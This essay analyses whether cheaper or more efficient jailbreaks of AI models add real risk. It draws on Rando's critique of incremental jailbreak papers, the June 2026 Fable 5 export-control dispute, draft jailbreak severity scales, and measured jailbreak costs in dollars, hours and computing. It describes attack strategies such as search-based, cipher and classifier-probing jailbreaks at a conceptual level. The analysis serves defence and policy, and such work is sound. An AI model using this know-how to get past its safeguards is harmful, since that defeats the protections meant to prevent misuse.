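This all assumes that defenders have a use for the latest version of an attack. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), Javier Rando argues that they mostly don't. Rando compares jailbreak research to the ImageNet competition, in which teams sought ever higher scores at recognising images. Rando thinks the field learns little from papers that offer a better way to exploit an old vulnerability instead of revealing a new one. As evidence, Rando points out that researchers still test models with the original version of GCG, an automatic search for text that defeats refusal training, rather than its slightly improved successors.

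Rando contrasts this with research on buffer overflows, a classic type of software flaw. After the first well-known paper on exploiting them, the important work introduced defences and fundamentally different attacks, and there was no stream of papers on minor variants. By the same reasoning, Rando sees little value in another role-play scenario or a small change that gets an attack past the latest patch, since everyone already knows that patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

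Later research partly supports this. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers attacking deployed safeguards. It cites papers from 2023 and 2024 for the academic ones, including the paper that introduced GCG. Testers with access to the best current attacks apparently had little need for the refinements published after those papers.

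Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, tested more directly whether stronger attacks are more useful to defenders. They ranked ten categories of attack by how often each broke an undefended model. They then built a separate defence from examples of each category and ranked the categories by how much safer those defences made the model. The two rankings barely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.215, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. With only ten categories, a correlation that low could easily be due to chance. The category that broke the model most often came seventh for usefulness. Role-play, which never broke it, came second, so an old and weak attack can still make good training material.

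Zhou and colleagues also explain why a variant of a known attack may add so little. Two attacks that expose the same weakness are partly redundant, so the researchers credit each attack with its Shapley value, which is the improvement it brings averaged over every order in which the attacks could be added. Suppose attacks A and B expose the same weakness, and either one alone would raise a model's safety score by 10 points, but both together would also raise it by only 10. Each gets a credit of 5 points. But researchers publish attacks in a particular order, and if B comes out after developers have trained on A, it adds nothing, so an unrelated attack that raises the score by 4 points would help more.

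In tests by Fang and colleagues, the two attacks that worked best against GPT-5.1 both dated from October 2025. A tester who used only the failed 2023 attacks would have thought the model very safe. Fang and colleagues think the successful attacks exposed different weaknesses by changing the form of the prompt or the pattern of the conversation. If so, the results don't count against Rando, because defenders gained from variety, which Rando favours, and not from small improvements to a familiar method.

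Rando's complaint is mainly about slightly higher success rates, so it applies less to large savings. Even if a tenfold cut in cost reveals no new weakness, it may let a tester check ten times as many models for an old one. The objection also doesn't count against Jailbreak Foundry, whose purpose is to make existing attacks comparable. It applies most clearly to a paper that makes a familiar attack a little cheaper on models already known to be weak.

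The ICLR Blogposts version of the post includes three replies that Rando collected from colleagues. Some said that researchers judge their own work's impact poorly and tend to think their paper is the one worth writing, so reviewers should share the responsibility. Rando agrees, but thinks essays like this one still encourage people to reflect. Rando also recommends asking colleagues and outside reviewers for their views early in a project.

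Others said that even incremental work has value because it brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may lead to breakthroughs. Rando largely agrees, but would prefer those people to work on problems where their effort would make more difference. There is some evidence that defence gets less attention than attack. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted the studies cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. Zhang argues that one new failure is often enough for an attack paper, while a defence has to survive everything reviewers can think of. The count may understate defensive work, since companies often keep their protections secret, but it suggests that published attacks don't automatically lead to published defences.

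The last reply was that systems are becoming more robust. Rando agrees that they are in practice, but credits most of the progress to closed systems with many components, which outsiders find hard to examine. Rando thinks worst-case robustness remains unsolved, and that growing secrecy makes it harder to tell whether anyone is solving it. That answer justifies efficiency research better than any of the replies do. Outside testers can't inspect a closed system and have to pay for every query, so an attack that needs a tenth as many queries may determine whether they can test the system at all.

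## The case for grading each improvement on a severity scale

Attackers benefit from the same savings as outside testers, so some people in the field would grade each jailbreak on a common scale instead of arguing about more efficient attacks as a class. They would give one grade for what a jailbreak lets someone do and another for how easily someone can do it, so an efficiency improvement could raise only the second. Developers have proposed such a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, to decide how urgently to respond to a reported jailbreak. Using it to judge whether a more efficient version adds to misuse would go beyond that purpose, though the extension is fairly natural.

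The idea came out of a June 2026 dispute over a single technique. The US government treated the technique as a threat to national security, while an outside expert said it wasn't a jailbreak.

### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work under Project Glasswing.

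Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. After learning of their report, the government placed both models under export controls, which governments had earlier used against some intrusion software. The order, imposed on 12 June, barred foreign nationals from using the models anywhere. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that this included foreigners working for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

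The government cited national security as its reason. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a commentary for security professionals, describes this as a simple worry that if people can jailbreak a leading model into helping with cyberattacks, that help may reach the wrong hands.

Anthropic accepted that the technique worked but argued it gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, weaker models such as Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

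According to Techzine, Katie Moussouris says no jailbreak occurred and claims to be the only outside expert to have read the Amazon report. Moussouris runs the firm Luta Security and helped pioneer bug bounties. The prompt that set off the ban was reportedly just "fix this code". More than a hundred security experts called on the government to withdraw the order.

Whether this was a jailbreak depends on what the safeguards were for. Anthropic says the technique got past a block only in the safety margin of probably harmless requests, and that it obtained routine defensive work. The exploit demonstration is harder to dismiss, because a list Anthropic published after the relaunch includes exploit development among the high-risk uses that Fable 5 should refuse. The argument that the demonstration was harmless therefore rests mainly on the fact that other models could produce it too.

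Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway. It blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. When Fable 5 blocks a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws, so the new block probably denied attackers little. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

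On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after what CyberScoop describes as weeks of negotiation and an agreement on new safeguards. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it.

Anthropic said that without an agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is, developers couldn't tell which reports to deal with first and governments couldn't tell when to step in. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave and colleagues say that developers listen to findings from FAR.AI, an outside tester, but dispute their severity and decide on their own when to fix the problems. New jailbreaks are unlikely to stop appearing. Resilient Cyber cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every hostile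 prompt. If there will always be more jailbreaks, developers need some way to rank them.

### The draft severity scale

On 30 June, Anthropic outlined four criteria that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It then turned them into an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The table combines the two versions.

| Axis | Low grade | High grade |
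|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is at an expert's level, or saves experts a lot of time |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

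The first two axes cover what the attacker gets, and the other two cover how soon the jailbreak could cause harm in practice. Graders add the four grades and convert the total into one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

Graders may raise the severity level if they think the calculated total understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic suggests raising it when a jailbreak has already produced something severe, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, when no fix is likely soon, or when the jailbreak becomes more dangerous combined with others.

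The scores on each axis are added together unless the capability gain is zero. In that case the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Without this exception, a famous one-line prompt that produced only textbook material would score points on the other axes and look serious.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. It imagines someone jailbreaking a model into finding the flaw that month, when by assumption no other tool could. The jailbreak would then provide a real capability gain and receive a higher severity level. If someone used the same jailbreak today, the model would find the same flaw, but every scanner already detects it, so the gain and the level would both fall to zero. A jailbreak can therefore become harmless on this scale without being fixed, once public tools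 can do the same thing.

By the same reasoning, the technique in the Amazon report would presumably be a CJS-0. That result is convenient for Anthropic, which had just lost access to its own market because of the report. But others, including a sceptical government, could easily repeat the comparison behind it by giving the same task to other models and seeing what they produce. That would be better than arguing over whether "jailbreak" applies.

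### One jailbreak before and after three improvements

A hypothetical jailbreak gets a well-defended model to do expert-level hacking work that no public tool can do. The method is public, but it relies on an automatic search to find a working prompt, and a newcomer needs 40 hours to get the search running. The finished prompt works about once in 20 tries, and each try takes three minutes. Before any improvement, this jailbreak would get high grades for capability gain and discoverability and a low grade for ease.

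Suppose three researchers each improve the jailbreak. The first cuts the computing needed for the search to a tenth. The second finds prompts that work about half the time. The third packages the whole search so that a newcomer can start it with one click. The savings in the table assume an attacker who makes 100 requests and values an hour at $20. Set-up therefore costs $800 and retries cost $2,000, plus the cost of computing. All of these figures are invented.

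| Improvement | Axis that moves | Total saved if computing costs $200 | Total saved if computing costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the computing | None | 6% | 79% |
| 2 tries per request instead of 20 | Ease of weaponization | 60% | 8% |
| One-click package | Ease of weaponization | 27% | 4% |

The saving in computing doesn't change any of the scores. The prompt unlocks the same work on the same targets, so capability gain and breadth stay the same. Graders judge ease by the human effort needed once the attacker has the "recipe", and running a machine overnight requires none. Discoverability is already at its maximum because the method is public. A grader might object that each new prompt is a separate technique, in which case the work of finding it would count under discoverability. But the draft measures that work in specialist time, so using less computing would matter only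 if it also saved the specialist's time.

When the computing costs $200, leaving it out of the scale does no harm, since the other two improvements save far more. At $20,000, the scale ranks the improvements in the wrong order. The one that saves this attacker almost four-fifths of the total doesn't raise the grade, while the two that save very little both do. A bill of that size is plausible, since FAR.AI put the price of a universal jailbreak for the best-guarded models above $14,000, though not all of that would be computing. The scale counts the human effort in the use cost but leaves out most of the search cost.

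Fewer retries clearly make the jailbreak easier to use, and they may also increase its capability gain, depending on what the failures look like. If the model refuses 19 times out of 20, the attacker loses only time. If it instead gives 19 plausible but useless answers, the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good one. Anthropic's draft then scores the capability gain lower, because the attacker is supplying judgement that the model should have supplied. Removing the useless answers would therefore raise the scores for both ease of use and capability gain. Fewer tries also lower the attacker's risk of a ban, which none of the four axes covers.

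The percentages for the packaged version leave out newcomers who would have given up before the 40 hours were over. Releasing the package can also raise the discoverability grade, though not in this example. If the method were secret, the release would raise that grade from the bottom to the top in a day. The researcher therefore has partial control over one of the four grades and can keep it low by showing the package only to the developer.

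The scale has only five levels, so a single improvement may not change the overall level. A series of improvements eventually could, as long as graders score each new version against outside tools. If they added each published version to the baseline, they would miss the improvements' combined effect.

### What counts as zero gain

Anthropic's draft measures capability gain against a baseline of the tools and information an attacker already has. If that baseline includes the older version of the same jailbreak, every efficiency improvement has zero gain by definition, the scoring stops, and all three researchers in the example have produced something merely informational. Anthropic can't intend this, because the draft gives full marks for discoverability to techniques that are already public, which would be pointless if publication added a technique to the baseline and reduced its gain to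 zero. The sensible reading is that graders should leave the jailbreak and its earlier versions out of the baseline.

It is less clear how to treat jailbreaks of other models. The draft's examples of existing tools are scanners, fuzzers and public collections of exploits, and the June outline adds weaker AI models. If a public jailbreak already unlocks an equally capable rival model, a new jailbreak of Fable 5 arguably gives attackers nothing, and the company with the weakest safeguards would set the baseline for everyone else. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, acknowledged the general difficulty in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), which says that how to set baselines "remains an open question".

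Because graders add the four grades together, a jailbreak with a tiny capability gain could still get a fairly high total if it is also broad, easy and public. If a second grader decides that the gain is zero, the same jailbreak drops to CJS-0. Multiplying the grades would avoid that jump, since a gain close to zero would also bring the whole score close to zero.

There is also a case for continuing the assessment when a jailbreak adds no capability, because it could still make a harm more frequent. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, a 2025 critique of treating a model's success on test tasks as direct evidence of danger, points out that risk assessments normally cover a harm's frequency and severity as well as the hazard itself. Suppose a jailbroken model writes malware no better than what a public kit produces, but in a minute instead of a week. Anthropic's draft gives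 a high grade to output that speeds up experts and looks for capabilities useful to experts "and not only novices", so the saved week might count for an expert but not for a novice.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, sets a different boundary. Its guide to judging which model capabilities are significant, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, has a checklist that includes any change in "speed, scale, reliability, concealment, or required expertise". By that standard, doing an old thing much faster is itself a capability, and the malware example would score above zero.

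The zero rule is reasonable because an attacker who can do just as well elsewhere loses very little when a developer blocks a jailbreak, and the developer's staff could be fixing something worse. But this holds only if the alternative is about as capable, cheap and easy to use as the jailbreak. That was probably true in the Amazon case, since the other models needed no elaborate effort, but it wasn't true in the malware case. Graders could deal with this by giving a zero only when existing tools match the jailbreak in both capability and ease, though this would bring ease partly into the first axis and make the two axes less distinct.

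The scale also covers only cyber misuse. Anthropic lists fraud, scams and general financial crime as outside the scope of the classifiers that the scale accompanies. The scale therefore doesn't cover the cheap kinds of abuse where small savings probably matter most.

### The industry version and the lessons of CVSS

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, a news analysis for Tom's Hardware, describes it as a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond to the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. The biggest difference is its backing. Anthropic had been working with a handful of partners, whereas the Forum represents an industry group whose members have all published safety frameworks that name advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according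 to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

That gives a common scale a better chance of adoption, but it doesn't answer an objection Resilient Cyber raised to the earlier draft. It argued that a scale owned by the companies whose products it rates will have trouble winning trust, as would a scale for software flaws run by software vendors. Resilient Cyber would prefer that an independent body run the scale, such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit that is developing a broader score for AI weaknesses. The commentary's author is a founding member of that project, as are representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so the alternative isn't free of industry influence either.

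All of these proposals are modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Security teams have used it for nearly two decades to decide which flaws to repair first. Version 4.0, released in 2023, includes two measures that are directly relevant to cheaper attacks.

In CVSS, *attack complexity* is high if an attacker has to get around defences built into the target, and low otherwise. It explicitly excludes the time and number of attempts an attack takes, so neither the more efficient search nor the smaller number of retries in the example would change the rating. Anthropic's draft does count retries, which makes it more sensitive to efficiency than CVSS is.

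In CVSS, *exploit maturity* records how far attackers have got in using a flaw. The lowest value means nobody has reported an exploit, the middle one means a demonstration is public, and the highest means either that someone has reported attacks or that a tool that simplifies them is available. A one-click package therefore moves a flaw from the middle value to the highest. CVSS treats packaging as a bigger step than Anthropic's draft does, at least for a flaw whose only public exploit was a demonstration. But exploit maturity is an optional addition to the basic score, which is what most people quote. The default is the highest value, so filling in the measure can lower a score but never raise it.

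Critics of CVSS mostly object to how people use it. Resilient Cyber says CVSS measures severity "in a vacuum", ignoring whether anyone is exploiting a flaw, whether attackers can reach the affected system and whether they can automate the attack. It cites research showing that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone works about as well as choosing them at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since issued a directive, BOD 26-04, that replaced CVSS with a decision procedure called SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) for setting federal agencies' repair deadlines.

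A jailbreak score could go wrong in the same way. Resilient Cyber notes that a technique would get the same grades whether it jailbreaks a customer-service chatbot or a model that controls a company's live systems, though the two events are very different. It suggests adding what the model can reach and what it can do without human approval. Organisations would have to fill in those details themselves, and Resilient Cyber predicts from the experience with CVSS that most won't.

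The more useful precedent for cheaper jailbreaks may be EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System. It estimates the chance that somebody will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days, rather than how severe the flaw is. It uses more than 1,400 pieces of information, including records from companies that watch for attacks. Resilient Cyber reports that teams using the third version of EPSS can cover the same risk as with CVSS for about an eighth of the repair work. One gap is that EPSS doesn't account for how important the affected system is to its owner.

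A similar forecast for jailbreaks would avoid the awkward treatment of computing, because it wouldn't matter which axis a saving belonged to. The forecast would rise if a tenfold cheaper search made misuse more likely, and would barely change if the search only saved money for people who were going to attack anyway. Building the forecast would require records of which jailbreaks people use against real services and how that use changed when a cheaper version came out.

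## Does the cost of a jailbreak hold attackers back?

The closest thing to such records is testers' measurements of how much money, time and computing they need to break a model. The amounts vary enormously between models. They are too small to deter anyone with the right tools on some leading models, but large enough on others that a large saving could matter.

### Prices in dollars

FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, is a detailed attempt to put a price on a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 with 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields. Half are technical requests whose content is dangerous whatever the reason for asking, and the other half openly state a harmful aim. A jailbreak counts as universal in a field if it works on at least 75 per cent of the requests in that field. When the testers made each request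 ten times without a jailbreak, Grok answered 15 of the 360 at least once, and the other three models answered two between them. Almost all the help the models gave in the main tests was therefore due to the jailbreaks.

The headline price is the amount the testers spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found by random search. It was $58 for Grok (63 jailbreaks) and $278 for Gemini (18 jailbreaks). The $24 figure for Grok in cyberattacks is the same kind of average.

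An average suits a tester who wants many jailbreaks, but an attacker needs only one. Many of the 63 may also be slight variants of each other, which makes the first one harder to find than the total suggests. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what a thrifty attacker would spend before finding a single universal jailbreak:

expected price ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate

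This attacker tries each candidate in turn on eight requests. If a candidate works on at least half of them, the attacker tests it on about a hundred more. Otherwise, the attacker moves on to the next one.

| Field | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 |
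| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 |

By this estimate, a cyber jailbreak for Grok costs more than eight times the headline price of $24. The models rank in the same order whichever assumption the testers varied, so the ranking is more reliable than any single price.

The short trial on eight requests is itself an efficiency improvement. An attacker who skipped it and tested every candidate in full would pay about $6,200 for a cyber jailbreak on Gemini instead of $581. The trial cuts the price more than tenfold without changing the jailbreaks, so an attacker whose budget lies between those two figures can afford the attack only because of it.

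The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound. If 1,000 independent trials all fail, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below about 3 in 1,000, so an attacker should expect to test at least 333 candidates. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing each candidate gives a minimum price. But the bound applies only to attackers who recombine the same techniques at random. An adaptive search might cost more or less, and FAR.AI didn't test any, so the estimate doesn't rule out a cleverer attacker succeeding for $5,000.

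The biology result for Grok and Gemini is also less certain than it looks. AI judges marked the answers, and people who checked 600 of them found that the judges had missed 23.6 per cent of the real successes overall and a third of those in biology. If the judges missed a third of every attack's successes, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score only 67 per cent and fail the 75 per cent test. The miss rate presumably varies between attacks, because the same judges recorded ten universal biological jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. Biology is probably still better defended, because both companies' services blocked at least 80 per cent of the plain biological requests before the model wrote anything.

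All these prices cover only tokens and are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They leave out wages and the cost of banned accounts. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, describes the figures as a measure of difficulty, "not a price anyone would pay on a market". An attacker who had to build the toolkit first would probably spend far more on that than on tokens.

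A few hundred dollars is unlikely to stop an attacker who has the tools to commit a serious crime. Clymer and colleagues' novice, with just under $30,000, could pay any of the finite prices in the table and have almost all of the money left. Reaching $14,200 would take nearly half the budget, and the novice might still find nothing. Cost may therefore deter some people from trying to jailbreak the two best-defended models, and from seeking biological help from any of the four.

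### Hours and attempts

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has measured how long its team takes to jailbreak them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, Davies (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The team needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first and more than seven hours for the second. On another model, the team took about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The latest models from different companies took between 30 minutes and five hours to jailbreak, but the team broke every model it tried.

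The first jailbreak took only ten minutes because the team used a public attack that it already knew and someone else had found. The second took seven hours, even for specialists who had been doing this work for two years, and a beginner might need far longer or never succeed. A would-be fraudster who gives up after an afternoon would get into the first model but not the second, unless somebody shared the second jailbreak.

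Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and the figures are now a year old. Gleave's more recent estimate of weeks for the best-defended models suggests that jailbreaks have kept taking longer to develop, though estimates from different testers using different methods aren't strictly comparable.

Davies credits the improvement to companies' spending on classifiers and extra training, and sees little sign that models become hard to jailbreak just by getting smarter. In a contest the Institute ran with Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly more robust. If Davies is right, a company that doesn't pay for safeguards can release a very capable model that costs almost nothing to jailbreak.

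Results for newer models are reported as success rates. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt would break a model's safeguards against chemical misuse at 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 18 tries on average for the first model and 71 for the second. The tokens for 71 tries are cheap, but the failures give the developer dozens of chances to notice the account. Each success is also only a single break, which is much less than a universal jailbreak.

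### Computing

Research on faster attacks mostly reduces the computing they need, so it helps to know how much computing a jailbreak takes. *Risk Under Pressure* counts the arithmetic operations an attack uses, including those of any second model that writes the prompts. Running a model with *N* parameters (the numbers it learned in training) over *L* tokens takes roughly 2*NL* operations. The paper's main score is the average computing used per request by the time an attack has succeeded on half of the requests.

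The experiments covered three attacks on ten small open models. The table compares two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, in trillions of operations.

| Attack | Smallest model | Model 14 times larger | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search using the model's internal workings | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20-fold |
| Prompts that a second model rewrites | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5-fold |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8-fold |

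All three attacks cost more on the larger model, but the cost of the most expensive one rose 20-fold, while the two cheaper ones rose less than threefold. An attacker who only wants an answer would choose the templates on either model. If a researcher made the internal search ten times faster, its cost on the larger model would fall from about 400 to 40. Templates would still be cheaper at 22.8, so the cost of the cheapest attack would not change.

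On a version of Qwen3 with extra safety training, however, the internal search costs 189 and templates cost 24.5. A tenfold saving would cut the cost of the search to 18.9 and make it the cheapest of the three, but the attacker's minimum cost would fall by only 23 per cent. The tenfold figure in a paper's abstract can therefore greatly overstate what an attacker saves.

None of these amounts would deter anyone. Even the internal search took at most ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or three minutes each. The models are small, and attackers would need much more computing for a large one. But the method requires access to the model's internals, so it works directly only on models the attacker can download.

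Computing is a poor measure for attacks on commercial services. *Fair ASR* (2026) objects that a single total combines resources with different practical limits, and that outsiders generally can't find out how much computing a closed model uses. It compares attacks by the number of calls to the target instead. *Risk Under Pressure* defends counting operations on the ground that they can be converted into energy, time or dollars once the hardware is known. That is reasonable for an attacker's own machine, but operations can't be converted into the risk of being banned from a service.

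### Whether the answers are any good

A cheap jailbreak is of little use to an attacker if it makes the model much less capable. A jailbroken model may answer a disguised question badly because it also has to decode it. FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy models lose when jailbroken, which they call the jailbreak tax. To avoid having to judge bomb instructions, they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as biology and mathematics, then jailbroke the models and marked their answers. All eight jailbreaks they tried got past the refusals on mathematics, but accuracy fell by up to 92 per cent.

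A year later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a paper from Anthropic, reported a much smaller loss in performance for the best models. The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and asked them scientific questions, mostly in biology. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its normal score. Opus 4.6, with the most time to think, lost 7.7 per cent.

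The two results conflict less than they seem to. The 92 per cent is the worst case, while the 7.7 per cent is an average for the strongest model. The researchers at Anthropic also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best, as a determined attacker would. The tasks differed too. Across the Claude models, the loss was almost twice as large on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning as on the one that needed the least (21.8 against 12.0 per cent), so it should be larger for mathematics than for recalling biological facts.

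The main reason, though, seems to be the models' ability. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks hide the question in a cipher, and a model that can't decode the question can't answer it. In a sample of transcripts, successful decoding correlated closely with correct answers, and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. As models improve, decoding takes up less of their ability.

The tax also raises the effective price of a correct answer. An attacker who can recognise correct answers pays the cost of one answer divided by the share that are correct. A 7.7 per cent loss of accuracy raises that price by about 8 per cent, a 33.1 per cent loss by about half, and a 92 per cent loss at least twelvefold. A loss as large as 92 per cent would also make many jailbreaks worthless to a beginner who can't tell good answers from bad.

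A strong model can lose some performance to a jailbreak and still be capable enough to misuse. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 beat an ordinary Sonnet 4.5, the middle model of the earlier generation, on every test. An attacker who would otherwise use the weaker model therefore gains from jailbreaking the stronger one.

Long tasks may be an exception. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training acted as an agent on a task with many steps, and a subset of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40 per cent on average. Errors can build up over many steps, and a cyberattack is more like that test than like a multiple-choice exam. This is only one result, but it is a reason not to assume that jailbreaks no longer reduce performance on the crimes people worry about most.

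Cheaper jailbreaks don't necessarily produce worse answers. Jailbreaks that added more tokens to the request tended to lower the quality of the answer more, with a rank correlation of 0.69. A shorter version of a known jailbreak would cost less per request and might also get better answers, in which case the efficiency improvement would add some new capability. The correlation doesn't prove that shortening a given prompt would improve the answers, since long prompts also tend to be complicated.

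The strongest attack in the study, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, reduced the performance of Opus 4.6 by just 2 per cent. It is an automatic search against the live classifier and one of the adaptive methods that FAR.AI left out. It got 92 to 100 per cent of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's classifiers on three models. Poor answers would not hold back an attacker who can afford that search, and making it cheaper would extend the same advantage to people who can't afford it now.

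### What attackers could use instead

The most obvious substitutes for a well-defended model are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how to govern these models, notes that developers can't recall a model after releasing it, and that users can get around its safeguards by jailbreaking it or fine-tuning it with a short round of extra training.

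Open-weight models aren't hard to jailbreak. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) reports that attacks spread over several messages succeeded between 26 and 93 per cent of the time, depending on the model, which was two to ten times the rate for single messages. An attacker would need only a handful of tries, on average, to jailbreak even the most resistant of those models, and no provider can ban someone who runs the model on their own computer. Davies also reports much less progress on safeguards for models that attackers can modify.

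If an open model can do what an attacker needs, a cheaper jailbreak for a closed model saves them little more than the trouble of running the open model themselves. The saving therefore matters mainly when only the closed model is good enough.

That advantage doesn't last long. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* cites the estimate by Bengio and colleagues that open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, even the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. The second estimate is based partly on science exams and users' votes on chatbot answers, so the lag could differ for a task such as breaking into a company network. WNYC singles out cybersecurity as an area where the gap may matter, because the strongest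 closed models have begun to write code that exploits the flaws they find.

A year is still a long time for a dangerous ability to be available only behind safeguards. During that year, the price of a jailbreak affects who can use the ability, and each new generation of closed models starts another period like this.

### How long a saving matters

AI prices fall quickly even without better jailbreaks, so a cheaper jailbreak may only lower attackers' costs sooner than they would have fallen anyway. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a graduate-level science exam fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in just under 18 months.

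If the cost of an attack fell at the same rate, an improvement that made it *s* times cheaper would bring each later price forward by

12 × log *s* ÷ log 13 months.

This is about 11 months for a tenfold saving, but the rate isn't constant. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when that level is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later.

| Saving | If costs fall 4.7-fold a year | If costs fall 13-fold a year | If costs fall 75-fold a year |
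|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| Tenfold | 18 months | 11 months | 6 months |
| Hundredfold | 36 months | 22 months | 13 months |

Ciosek and colleagues made text attacks 2 to 2.4 times faster, which would be worth three or four months at the middle rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites studies that give a wider range for the annual fall, from about threefold on one mathematics test to a thousandfold at some levels of performance. At those rates, a tenfold saving would be worth nearly two years or four months, respectively.

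The head start is up to eleven months, depending on the attacker's budget. Suppose a jailbreak costs $10,000 and a new method cuts that to $1,000. Someone with $5,000 would have waited about three months to afford the old method and can now attack immediately. Someone with $500 would have waited 14 months and now waits three. Someone with $20,000 gains no time because they could already afford the old method.

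The calculation rests on several assumptions, and some are doubtful:

- The attack's cost consists of AI use that gets cheaper at the general rate. Wages and lost accounts don't fall 13-fold a year, so a saving in human work could matter for much longer.
- The attacker can switch to cheaper models as they appear. The estimate by Roodman and Bye is for a level of performance, and the price of one particular model may hardly change. If only the newest model will do, the attacker pays the newest model's price.
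- The trend continues. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, bases the 13-fold rate on five benchmarks and on data since 2023, which is a short record to project from.
- Safeguards stay equally hard to break, and no developer repairs the weakness in the meantime.

The last assumption is probably the weakest. If the work needed for a jailbreak doubled each year, the price would fall 6.5-fold a year instead of 13-fold, and a tenfold saving would be worth 15 months of waiting. In the comparison by Davies, the work grew at least 42-fold in six months, while a 13-fold annual fall in prices amounts to only 3.6-fold over the same period. If computing costs had followed the testers' hours, the price of a jailbreak would have risen almost twelvefold. In that case, a better method would give attackers a saving they could not get by waiting.

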